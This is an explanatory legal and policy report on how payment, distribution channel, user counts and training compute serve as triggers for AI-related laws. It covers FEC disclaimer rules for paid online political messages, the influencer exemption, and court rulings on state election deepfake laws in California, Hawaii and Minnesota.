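# Payment, channel, user numbers and computing power as triggers for AI rules, and what each leaves uncovered

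## What a legal trigger is and why lawmakers use proxies

A legal trigger is a fact that must be present before a legal duty applies. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used four triggers for artificial intelligence (AI): whether someone paid to spread a message, which channel carried it, how many people use a service, and how much computation a developer used to train a model. Each is a proxy, a fact that is harmless in itself but easy to measure, and that stands in for something lawmakers care about but cannot measure directly.

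With a speed limit, for example, the harm is death and injury in crashes, the trigger is driving above a set speed, say 55 miles per hour, and the consequence is a fine. An AI law would more often impose a duty, such as labelling a video or publishing a safety plan. A legislature can change any one of these parts without changing the others, so an objection to the trigger (the line is in the wrong place) is not necessarily an objection to the duty (nobody should have to publish a safety plan). People arguing about AI laws often confuse the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) separate them in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to companies that spend above a certain sum, while leaving open whether the duties should be light or heavy.

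Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, treats a rule as a generalization that officials keep applying even where it gives the wrong result. One of his examples is the minimum driving age of sixteen, since some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults do not. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones. A speed limit of 55 is both, because some people drive safely above it and others drive dangerously below it.

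| | Harmful (dangerous driving) | Harmless (safe driving) |
|---|---|---|
| Caught (above 55 mph) | 80 mph in heavy traffic: the rule works | 60 mph on a dry, straight, empty road: over-inclusion |
| Not caught (55 mph or below) | 50 mph on ice in fog: under-inclusion | 45 mph on a clear day: the rule rightly does not apply |

An officer who ignored the limit whenever a driver seemed safe would be using 55 as a rule of thumb. The case for fining the careful driver anyway rests on distrust of whoever does the judging. DeCew (1994), a review of *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer's book-length account of his theory, explains that a fixed rule protects against an official's bias, ignorance or confusion. It also settles who has the power to decide, since the legislature has already determined how fast is too fast and the officer reads the speed. DeCew expected many readers to remain unpersuaded,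 among them followers of the legal theorist Lon Fuller. Fuller would have allowed a vehicle to be put up as a memorial in a park that bans vehicles, because the ban exists for peace and quiet. For Schauer, the wording still gives a reason to keep it out.

### Rules and standards

A legislature that finds a number too crude can instead write an open standard, such as "drive safely", and let officers and courts work out what it means. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court settles the content of a standard afterwards. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of water pollution. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release, while a standard bans the release of "hazardous" substances and leaves a court to decide later whether a particular one was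 hazardous.

Rules take more work to write, while standards take more work to use, because everyone who acts under a standard has to work out what it means and then a court has to do so again. The extra work of drafting a rule is therefore worthwhile when a great many people act under it, as drivers and advertisers do. This argument is weaker for the most advanced AI, where Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten developers in the United States, so the case for a fixed number has to rest mostly on other grounds.

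Rules can be complex. Tax codes are rules, and Kaplow observes that they are far more detailed than the answer a jury would give if simply asked how much tax someone owes. A lawmaker who finds a single number too blunt can write a more detailed rule instead of switching to a standard, for example by adding a revenue threshold to a compute threshold.

In 1995, after the national speed limit of 55 ended, Montana went back to an older law that set no number and required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" for the conditions. The next year a patrol officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving a nearly new sports car at 85 miles per hour on a dry and almost empty rural highway. The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) includes a transcript of the argument, in which the judges asked the Attorney General what speed would have been lawful at that spot.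 He could not give one. They then asked what speed would be safe from prosecution in a new car, on a dry interstate, on a clear day. He answered that it depended on the place and ultimately on the officer, and the state had about 190 officers on the road.

The court struck down the speed provision as too vague. Drivers could not know what the law forbade, and enforcement depended on the opinion of whichever officer was on duty. The vote was 4 to 3, and the legislature adopted numerical limits the following year, according to *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, a piece on Stanko by the local radio station 930 KMPT. The judges left the state free to prosecute reckless and careless driving, so someone who endangers people while driving below the posted limit can still face charges. Other states combine a general standard with a numerical limit. New York State's *Basic rule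 and maximum limits* forbids any speed that is not "reasonable and prudent" and any speed above 55.

### Four triggers and the life of a model

A payment trigger depends on paid distribution, meaning that someone pays a platform, broadcaster or publisher to show a message to people. Organic distribution is the spread of a message through ordinary posting, sharing and recommendation, without payment to the platform. The same AI-made video of a candidate can spread both ways at once, and a law with a payment trigger then covers only the copy that someone paid to place. A channel trigger depends on how a message or AI system reaches people, such as through a phone call, a broadcast, an app or a search engine. A cloned voice in a phone call may be illegal under a telephone law, which does not cover the same recording on a website.

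A user-number trigger applies duties to a service when the number of people using it over some period exceeds a threshold, which for the largest platforms in the EU is 45 million a month. The concern is reach. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that some models may do harm in proportion to how many people use them.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOPs, that a developer's computers carry out to train a model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares measuring it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. American state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations and the EU at 10^25, a tenth as many. Some laws and bills add a test of the company's revenue or spending.

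An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot goes through several stages, and the differences between them matter for all four triggers. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing, much of it from the public internet. In later training, developers adjust the model with smaller, chosen datasets and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. When compute thresholds first appeared, people usually assumed that pre-training took about 99 percent of the computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 observers put later training at 10 to 20 percent, and that many expected the share to grow. After training, the developer may run the model inside the company without releasing it, which is called internal use. Release makes the model available to outsiders, either as a service or as files to download. Inference means running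 the trained model to produce answers. A single answer takes little computation, but for a service with hundreds of millions of users the total can exceed that used in training by several orders of magnitude, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Developers can also train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation that passes on much of the larger model's ability at low cost.

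Each trigger applies at a different point in this sequence. A developer can cross a compute threshold before anyone outside the company has seen the model. A count of public users starts at release, and payment and channel matter only once someone sends out a message that the model helped to make. A model used only internally has no public users, advertisements or channel to the public, so of the four triggers only training compute can bring it under a law. Training compute is less useful for governing what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026), on the governance of inference, accepts a compute threshold as a useful first screen but not for that later purpose. This weakness has grown as developers have learned to get better answers from a model by letting it compute for longer on each question.

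### Why lawmakers choose a proxy

The most obvious reason to use proxies is that they are easier to measure. No instrument can measure how dangerous a model or a video is, but an advertiser's payment leaves an invoice and a phone call leaves a record. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, rates compute as fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Ball and Ramakrishnan are much less sure that it is easy to define. For example, a definition has to settle whether to count the computation one model uses to write training material for another, and whether to count repeated steps twice when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved point. A legislature can settle such questions, but only one by one, and two states may settle them differently.

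A proxy can also be known early. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, but they can generally test a model's abilities only once it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if discovering a dangerous property triggered the law, developers would have a reason not to look for one, and for now the public depends on them to look. This seems the strongest argument for a proxy in frontier AI, and it applies whether the proxy is computing power or company spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer.

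Proxies can also spare smaller organizations the burden of regulation. CSET estimates that training the models that use the most computation costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a threshold at that level leaves out universities and small firms without a separate exemption. A threshold on user numbers does much the same for small platforms. A threshold set too low loses this advantage. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) describes the result as a compliance tax, with audits and reports required from developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and a regime meant for exceptional cases no longer limited to them.

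Some triggers reflect the limits of an agency's power more than any theory of harm. An agency can act only under authority from a statute, and since the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined "small" motors to include those of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small, and lost in 2011 because the department's reading was reasonable. Today a court would decide for itself which side had read the statute better. An agency's rules on AI are therefore more likely to survive a court challenge if they start from a fact its statute already names, such as a phone call.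 That is how the US telephone regulator came to regulate AI-generated voices.

Constitutional law also gives lawmakers reason to use proxies. Stanko's case shows that courts can strike down a penal law with no measurable line. Laws on speech must also satisfy the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee of the US Constitution, and American courts have been readier to accept disclosure duties on paid political advertising than restrictions on what people say for free. A payment trigger may therefore survive in court where a broader one would not, even if it leaves out most of what circulates online.

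### Four questions to put to a trigger

It makes sense to ask first why lawmakers chose a trigger, because one that an agency inherited from an old statute needs a different defence from one that a legislature newly chose. The other questions are who measures the trigger and how, what falls outside it, and whether anyone can fix it.

It matters who measures a trigger, because the regulated company often holds the only figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that, under existing compute rules, governments rely on totals that developers report themselves and have no independent technical means of checking them. A payment is easier to check because it has two parties, and an investigator can compare their books.

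The cases a trigger misses deserve more attention than those it covers by mistake, because officials can correct those mistakes more easily. Schauer gives the example of a restaurant with a "no dogs" sign. Letting in a guide dog seems a small departure from the rule, but using the sign to turn away bears and pigs asserts much more authority, since whoever wrote it said nothing about them. He adds that this depends on how much one fears officials who overreach. Still, a regulator can usually decline to pursue a harmless case, whereas filling a gap tends to need new legislation.

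A proxy is hardest to fix when its link to the harm is indirect. Training compute is a proxy for a model's abilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk, so the trigger can become inaccurate at either step. Companies may also find ways to avoid it, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore argues that lawmakers should keep any such threshold open to change. But a US agency normally has to publish a proposed change and take comments, a process that can last from a few months to several years. A number written into a statute stays there until the legislature amends it, unless the statute lets a regulator change it, as the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the 10^25 threshold. In the 1990s, for example, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its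 theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls did little or nothing.

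## US federal election rules: online messages placed for a fee

US federal election law requires some political messages to carry a disclaimer stating who paid for the message and whether a candidate authorized it. Online, this requirement depends mostly on whether someone paid a website or platform to show the message. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, adopted this payment trigger in 2006, after a court rejected its attempt to leave the internet out altogether. It has since widened the trigger twice, but never to cover campaign payments to influencers for posts.

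### How payment became the test

The Federal Election Commission's (FEC) first ruling on the internet did not depend on payment. In 1995 NewtWatch, a political committee (an organization that raises and spends money to influence federal elections), asked about its plan for a website with public information on officeholders. The FEC answered that the site was a form of "general public political advertising" and needed a disclaimer, and it added this view to its rules that year. Stevenson, Stipanovic and colleagues (2022), lawyers at the FEC, recount this history in *Draft Final Rule and Explanation and Justification for Internet Communication Disclaimers*.

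The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 introduced the term "public communication". The definition listed broadcast, cable and satellite, newspapers, magazines, billboards, mass mailings, telephone banks and any other form of general public political advertising. It did not mention the internet. The Commission copied the definition into its rules and added a sentence that excluded everything online. Political committees still had to put disclaimers on their own websites and mass emails, but hardly anyone else had to.

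The exclusion also weakened the rules on coordination, under which spending that an outside group plans with a campaign can count as a contribution to that campaign. A group could now work as closely as it liked with a campaign on online ads without the ads counting as contributions. Christopher Shays and Martin Meehan, who had sponsored the act in the House of Representatives, sued. In *Shays v. FEC* (2004), the federal district court in Washington agreed with them. It held that some, but not all, internet communications were clearly general public political advertising, and that the Commission had to work out which. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2005.

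The Federal Election Commission's 2006 rule covered online messages only if they were placed for a fee on another person's website. The FEC's *Internet Communications* (2006) explains why. Congress had not listed the internet in the statute, so an online message could be covered only under the catch-all for advertising, and the Commission quoted dictionaries to show that advertising ordinarily means paid announcements. In addition, a speaker who wants to use the media that Congress did list, such as television or newspapers, ordinarily has to pay the owner each time, whereas someone who writes on their own website pays no such fee. The Commission compared the website to a soapbox in a public square. An advertiser, by contrast, pays for access to "an established audience using a forum controlled by another person", a phrase that critics later used against the Commission.

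The Commission's other main reason was to protect unpaid political speech. Most of the more than 800 comments it had received asked for little or no regulation. Bloggers, unlike corporations that buy television time, usually cannot afford lawyers, and several commenters expected them to stop posting rather than work out what the rules required. The Commission added that it had seen no evidence of online activity corrupting candidates.

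Payment was a sensible trigger for campaign finance law, which deals with who spends money and on whose behalf. The same rule is a weak protection against fake videos, which can deceive voters just as well when they spread for free.

In 2006, some commenters wanted the rule to apply only above a minimum price, since a blog ad could cost as little as 10 dollars a week. The Commission refused because the statute set no minimum and even a cheap billboard on a remote road counted, but it promised to use discretion over trivial sums. One commenter wanted the rule to cover ads exchanged for something other than money, such as a link in return. Two others warned that such exchanges would be hard to value, and the Commission kept the word "fee".

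### Apps, boosted posts and influencers

The rules' use of the word "website" left it unclear whether they covered ads in apps. *FEC Updates Online Ad Disclaimer Rules*, a 2023 comment in the Harvard Law Review, gives the example of an ad by Senator Bernie Sanders that would need a disclaimer on Facebook's website but arguably not in its app. The rules also exempt items that have no room for a disclaimer, such as bumper stickers. In 2011 Facebook asked whether this exemption covered its ads of up to 160 characters, but the commissioners could not reach the four votes needed for any answer. The Commission opened a rulemaking that year and finished it in 2022.

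The December 2022 rule replaced "website" with "website, digital device, application, or advertising platform". It also requires that viewers be able to see the disclaimer without clicking and that, in a video, it stay visible for at least four seconds (FEC, *Commission adopts final rule on internet communications disclaimers*, 2022). If a full disclaimer would take up more than a quarter of the ad, the advertiser may name the payer briefly and put the rest one click away.

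An earlier draft covered messages "placed or promoted" for a fee. Sean Cooksey, a Republican commissioner, called that draft burdensome and confusing. The Commission cancelled the vote on it, dropped the word "promoted", and adopted the narrower text 5 to 0. Under that text, a campaign could post a video for free, then pay the platform to show it to more people, and argue that it had never paid to place it.

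The Commission closed that gap in December 2023, in a rule published the following month as *Technological Modernization* (2024). A message now counts as promoted for a fee when someone pays a platform "to increase the circulation, prominence, or availability of the communication". The change drew only six substantive comments, three for and three against. Opponents worried that the new wording would cover a campaign's ordinary spending on staff and design, so the definition counts only payments to the website, device, app or ad platform.

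That answer also exempted influencers, people who post to a large personal following and often earn money from it. In the Commission's examples, a committee pays someone to share its video with their followers or to write their own post for them. Neither post is a public communication, because the followers chose to hear from that person.

### The test applied to an AI video

Applying the rule takes four steps:

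1. Look at who is behind the message and what is in it. A political committee needs a disclaimer on any public communication. Anyone else needs one online only if the message expressly urges people to elect or defeat a federal candidate, or asks for a contribution.
2. Look at where the message appears. It has to be on a website, device, app or ad platform that belongs to someone else.
3. Look for a payment to that site or platform, either to place the message or to spread it further.
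4. Check the exceptions for small items and for media where a disclaimer is impracticable.

A political committee must also put a disclaimer on its public website and on any email it sends in more than 500 similar copies, whether or not it pays anyone.

Suppose a Senate campaign uses AI to make a video in which its opponent seems to admit taking bribes.

| How the video reaches voters | Who receives money or benefits | Disclaimer on the video |
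|---|---|---|
| The campaign posts it and pays to boost it | The platform | Required |
| The campaign posts it free on social media | Nobody | Not required |
| An influencer posts it for the campaign | The influencer | Not required |
| Supporters make and post it, and the campaign gives them access or gifts | The supporters | Not required |

If anyone pays the platform to boost the influencer's post, the post then needs a disclaimer, as Axios explained in *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* when the draft rule came out. Replacing the supporters' gifts with cash would not change the result, because the campaign still would not be paying the platform.

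None of the four steps depends on whether the video is genuine. Even in the first case, the disclaimer gives only the name of the campaign that paid, so a viewer may read it and still believe the confession. It is useful for showing voters whose interest a message serves, but it does not show whether the message was made with AI.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, relied on a different part of the law. The Federal Election Campaign Act forbids candidates and their agents to pose fraudulently as speaking or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. It also forbids anyone to raise money by posing as a candidate or party. Neither ban depends on paid distribution. In 2023 Public Citizen asked the Commission for a rule making clear that the first ban covers deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign ads. In September 2024 the Commission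 declined to write one and instead issued an interpretive rule, which states how an agency reads existing law. Under the Commission's reading, the ban applies whatever technology the impostor uses.

A campaign that issues a fake press release under its opponent's name is clearly posing as the opponent. The interpretive rule still lets a campaign that circulates an AI video of its opponent argue that it was speaking about the opponent, on its own behalf. The first ban also covers only candidates and their agents, so independent supporters fall outside it unless they use the fake to raise money. Many state legislatures have gone further and passed deepfake laws that apply even without payment.

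### What campaigns do without a disclaimer

The best documented case of concealed payment involves Chorus, a liberal nonprofit. In 2025 *Wired* reported that Chorus had offered dozens of Democratic influencers 8,000 dollars a month to join a programme to strengthen the party's message online. The contracts reportedly barred them from disclosing the arrangement, and federal election law did not require their posts to disclose the money. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election rules, uses Chorus as a main example in its *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025).

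The Dilley Meme Team, a network of Trump supporters led by Brenden Dilley, produced AI-generated and deepfake content during the 2024 campaign, and Trump's campaign often reshared it. According to Weber (2026), in *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole*, the team received gifts, special press credentials and behind-the-scenes footage in return, but no cash payment. Weber points out that direct payments might not have triggered disclosure either, although some analysts saw the absence of money as the problem. The campaign paid nothing to reshare the content and needed no disclaimer, so AI content passed from supporters to the campaign and on to voters without triggering the rule at any point.

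A paid campaign message can also look like an unpaid joke. In 2022 John Fetterman's Senate campaign in Pennsylvania paid the reality television star Nicole Polizzi, known as Snooki, for a video teasing his opponent, Mehmet Oz, about having moved from New Jersey. The video, which went viral after Fetterman's account posted it, did not disclose the payment.

Campaign filings give some idea of the sums. The Biden and Harris campaign reported nearly 4 million dollars in 2024 for "digital consulting" by Village Marketing Agency, which offers influencer marketing. Priorities USA, a committee supporting Harris, reportedly spent 1 million dollars on influencers and expected to pay 5,000 to 15,000 dollars for a single post. It let the creators decide what to disclose. The Republican National Committee reported 350,000 dollars to Creator Grid, which connects candidates with conservative influencers.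 These amounts are tiny compared with the estimated 8.9 billion dollars that campaigns and their backers spent on advertising in 2022. They are also a minimum, because much of the money passes through agencies and subcontractors, and the filings don't show which posts it bought.

There is less evidence that such posts change votes. Weber cites a study of Germany's 2021 election in which six percent of voters said influencers had helped them decide, but that figure is self-reported and covers unpaid as well as paid content. The American cases do show that supporters of both parties use the routes the rule leaves open, and that at least one group seems to have written secrecy into its contracts.

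### The dispute over influencers

Republican commissioners defended the exemption as protection for political speech. When the final draft appeared in December 2023, Cooksey called it "a win for free speech on the internet" and told Axios that it limited disclaimers to traditional paid ads. A year earlier, his Republican colleagues Allen Dickerson and James Trainor had argued that strict disclosure rules can burden core political speech, and that a disclaimer should therefore only tell viewers who funded an ad.

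Two Democratic commissioners, Ellen Weintraub and Shana Broussard, objected that the Commission had "missed a golden opportunity". They pointed out that influencers must already disclose payment when they endorse a brand of toothpaste, and asked why a candidate should be different. That disclosure rule comes from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices commercial advertising and requires endorsers to reveal any material connection to a brand, meaning any benefit, including gifts. The Dilley Meme Team's perks would count under that test.

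Both sides accept that a payer may have to identify itself, but they disagree about whether an influencer's page is more like a soapbox or a newspaper. The Commission argues that influencers speak to followers who sought out their posts. Campaign Legal Center replies, using the Commission's own phrase from 2006, that a campaign that hires an influencer is paying for an established audience that someone else built. The reply is persuasive because newspaper subscribers also chose what they read, and a political ad in a newspaper still needs a disclaimer. But a newspaper ad is separate from the reporters' own words, while a sponsored post mixes the payer's message with opinions the influencer may sincerely hold. One climate influencer said that whether he disclosed a payment depended on the extent to which he would have made the post anyway.

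The two sides also disagree about whether public filings can replace a disclaimer. In 2006 the Commission declined to make bloggers disclose payments from candidates, partly because campaigns already had to report those payments. Campaign Legal Center answers that campaigns now pay agencies, so the influencer's name usually does not appear in the filings. Even when it does, a viewer would have to wait for the filing and then search for it on the FEC's website. This is the petition's strongest argument, because the filings usually no longer contain the information that the Commission relied on.

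The burden on small speakers is harder to judge. Campaign Legal Center suggests setting a minimum payment so that casual bloggers stay exempt. But the Commission rejected a minimum in 2006 because it saw no basis for one in the statute, and it would have to explain why it now sees one. It might do better to rely on another of its 2006 decisions, which treats the advertiser, not the website owner, as the one making the communication. The campaign would then be responsible for a missing disclaimer on a sponsored post, and the influencer would not need legal advice.

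In June 2024 the Texas Ethics Commission voted 7 to 0 to require influencers to disclose payment for political advertising, after reports that a company run by allies of the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, had recruited influencers to defend him during his impeachment. A federal rule would probably face a court challenge. The Harvard Law Review comment notes that the Supreme Court has almost always upheld disclosure laws, but that judges have lately grown more sceptical of them.

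The petition asks the Commission to count messages "created or promoted for a fee" as public communications, whoever receives the money. Granting it would still leave out some messages its supporters want covered. The first step of the test would remain, so posts funded by a nonprofit would need no disclaimer if the nonprofit is not a political committee and the posts neither urge a vote for or against a candidate nor ask for money. Much of what Chorus paid for may have been of that kind. Posts by people who receive only access or gifts would also stay outside the rules unless the Commission changed what it means by a fee. Weber proposes making that change by borrowing the material connection test.

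### A petition without a commission to decide it

Campaign Legal Center filed its petition in October 2025, when the FEC could not vote on it. The FEC needs four of its six seats filled to do business and four votes to make or amend a rule. It had lost its quorum that spring, after resignations and President Trump's dismissal of Weintraub. It has not met since, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). The FEC has therefore not decided the petition, and the exemption stayed in force through the 2026 midterm elections.

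Enforcement of the existing rule stopped too. During the midterms, a campaign could have paid to boost an AI video with no disclaimer and faced no penalty from the Commission at the time. Staff kept processing financial reports and flagging errors, but only commissioners can approve a case. By December 2026, more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting, and about a third were close to the five-year limit for civil penalties. That limit is further off for violations from the 2026 campaign, so a restored Commission could still pursue them.

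On 7 December 2026 the Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who would bring the Commission to four members. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, thought their confirmation likely. The two sitting commissioners are both Democrats, and one, Broussard, objected to the influencer exemption in 2023. But with four members every vote has to be unanimous, so the petition would need the support of both Republicans.

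## State election deepfake laws that apply without payment

Federal disclaimer rules for online messages depend on whether someone placed the message for a fee. Many states have dropped that trigger for election deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings of people such as candidates. Under these laws, a supporter who posts a fake for free can be as liable as a campaign that buys airtime for it. By July 2026, 31 states had laws on AI-generated election content, according to *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* by MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation. Federal judges have ruled against California's and Hawaii's laws.

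### Advertisements, distribution and platforms

Some state laws cover only political advertisements. Disclosure in these ads is the most common approach, according to *Regulating AI in Political Media*, a survey from Washington University's law school. California's AB 2355, for example, requires political committees to disclose AI use in their ads with the sentence "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". The law stays close to the federal payment trigger and leaves a similar gap, because someone who makes a fake at home and posts it for free is not a committee.

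The word "advertisement" in a statute does not always imply payment. Hawaii's Act 191 defined it as "any communication" that identifies a candidate or ballot question and takes a side. The state's lawyers conceded that the act could cover a private message seen by one person, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

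Other laws apply to anyone who distributes deceptive content near an election. California's *AB 2839* (2024) forbids people to "knowingly distribute an advertisement or other election communication containing materially deceptive content" with malice. Content is materially deceptive if a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. The ban starts 120 days before an election and, for some content, lasts until 60 days after it. Most states with a time limit use 90 days, and Texas uses 30. In most states a clear label makes the content lawful, but MultiState counts four states, including Minnesota and Texas, that ban deceptive deepfakes even when they are labeled.

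California's AB 2655 puts duties on platforms instead of the people who post. It is triggered partly by user numbers, since it covers any website, app, ad network or search engine with a million or more users in California over the previous year, as Skadden's *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content* (2024) explains. According to the California State Assembly (2024), a large platform would have to remove the worst fakes after a complaint and label milder ones as manipulated. Few states have tried this, and most state election deepfake laws exempt platforms.

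### AB 2839 and the First Amendment

The First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than commercial advertising, so a regulator can require a toothpaste brand to disclose a paid endorsement far more easily than it can require someone mocking a candidate to add a label. Paying for a political message does not make it commercial speech, but judges have applied a less strict test to rules that make campaign spenders identify themselves, so rules triggered by payment are easier to defend in court.

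Laws that restrict political speech because of its content face strict scrutiny. The state must show a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to recognize a general exception to First Amendment protection for false statements, though it kept older exceptions such as defamation and fraud, which usually require proof of actual harm.

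In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as Mr Reagan, published a mock campaign ad, labelled as a parody, in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video, and Kohls sued minutes after Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 that September, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account of the case by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

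On 2 October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 while the case continued. He accepted that the state had a valid interest in protecting elections but found the law too broad (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024). He made the block permanent in August 2025 (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2025).

Mendez treated AB 2839 as viewpoint discrimination because it punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes that would help one. He also objected that anyone who received the content could sue, even over a repost. Defamation law lets only the person harmed sue.

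California argued that satirists could add a label. Mendez found that the required label would often fill the whole screen, and that forcing one on a parody "would kill the joke". The state asked him to apply the more lenient test used for campaign finance disclosure, but he refused because the label would change a creative work. Federal disclaimers tell viewers who paid for an ad, while California's label would have told them that the work was satire.

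He also found the law too vague. Whether a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders hurts or helps that candidate depends on who is watching. When he asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position. Montana's Attorney General had similar trouble naming a lawful speed in Stanko's case. A vague rule does more damage when it restricts speech, because cautious people stop talking.

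Mendez agreed that deepfakes threaten elections, so the case depended on whether less restrictive measures would work. California's expert said that fakes are memorable and spread too fast for officials to correct. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on X, as a remedy already in wide use. Neither side's evidence seems conclusive for a fake released the night before an election, but the state had the burden of proof, so the uncertainty weakened its case.

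Hawaii lost for similar reasons on 30 January 2026, three days before its law, Act 191, was due to take effect again for the election year. Act 191 was broader than AB 2839. It carried criminal penalties and required only reckless disregard of a risk of harming a candidate or changing votes. Judge Shanlyn Park found that the state had not shown why public education or its existing laws on defamation and election fraud would fail. The state's expert accepted that media literacy helps people spot deepfakes and objected mainly that teaching it would cost more than a ban. In response, Park cited Supreme Court precedent that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency.

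AB 2839 is still on the statute book, but the injunction stops California officials from enforcing it against the named plaintiffs (Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert). The order does not directly protect other Californians from lawsuits by private recipients, although its reasoning would give them a strong defence.

### AB 2655 and Section 230

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides state laws that impose liability inconsistent with it. A platform that hosts a defamatory video usually cannot be sued over it, though the person who uploaded it can.

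X and the video platform Rumble argued that AB 2655 would make them liable for users' posts, and Judge Mendez agreed. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (20 August 2025) permanently bars the state from enforcing any part of the law against the two companies. It also declares that applying AB 2655 to any provider of an "interactive computer service", Section 230's term for sites such as these, violates Section 230. Because that settled the case, Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

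A platform can find and remove thousands of copies of a deepfake, while a suit against the person who first posted it may leave the copies online. A state legislature cannot remove platforms' legal protection by drafting more carefully, because only Congress can amend Section 230. A user-number threshold does not help either, because the protection covers services of every size.

California appealed in September 2025. In their March 2026 reply, the companies and other plaintiffs also argued that AB 2655 is unconstitutional, which gives the appeals court a second ground for striking it down. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

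### Minnesota's ban

In 2023, Minnesota made it a crime to spread an election deepfake. The content must be realistic enough for a reasonable viewer or listener to believe the person depicted really said or did those things. The person spreading it must know, or have reason to know, that it is a deepfake, lack the depicted person's consent, and intend to injure a candidate or influence an election. The ban applies in the 90 days before an election and, since 2024, before party nominating conventions and during absentee voting. A state or local candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office.

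Kohls sued there too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared the Harris video. They failed to get an emergency order, and the courts did not rule on free speech. *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026), the appeals court's opinion, held that Franson, who had voted for the law, had waited more than sixteen months to ask for the order, too long to claim that she urgently needed it.

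The opinion's treatment of labels matters more. Colloton held that Kohls's videos were not deepfakes under the statute because he marked them as parodies, so no reasonable person would take them as fact. Franson's post of the same video was arguably criminal, because she had reshared a post by Elon Musk that did not mention parody, and a governor and a US senator had reportedly believed the video was realistic.

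In a petition for rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" appeared in the video's title but not in the video itself, and that the statute has no exception for labeled videos. The second objection has some support, since MultiState and WashU Law both read Minnesota's ban as applying with or without a label. But a court can sometimes avoid striking down a law by reading it narrowly, and Colloton's reading excludes from the ban the kind of satire that concerned the judges in California and Hawaii.

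X separately challenged Minnesota's law. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reports that in December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused X's request for an early ruling because the company had not shown that the ban could harm it. The law targets people who knowingly spread deepfakes to affect elections, which does not include merely hosting them. According to MultiState, the law was still in force in July 2026 and no court had ruled on whether it is constitutional.

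### Two fakes from 2026

In 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an AI video of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. The video carried a small label. The same year a White House account posted a photograph of a protester after her arrest, altered to show her crying. The table applies each type of law to both fakes, assuming the law was in force and unblocked where the fake appeared.

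| Law | Talarico video | White House photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Label on committee ads (AB 2355) | Covered if it counts as an ad, but a proper label would satisfy the law | Not covered: no political committee or campaign ad |
| Ban on distribution near an election (AB 2839) | Covered within 120 days of the vote if viewers would think it real | Not covered: she was not a candidate or election official |
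| Ban on realistic fakes (Minnesota) | Covered near an election if viewers would believe it despite the label | Covered only if posted near an election to influence the result |
| Duties on large platforms (AB 2655) | Covered near an election | Not covered: not about a candidate or voting |

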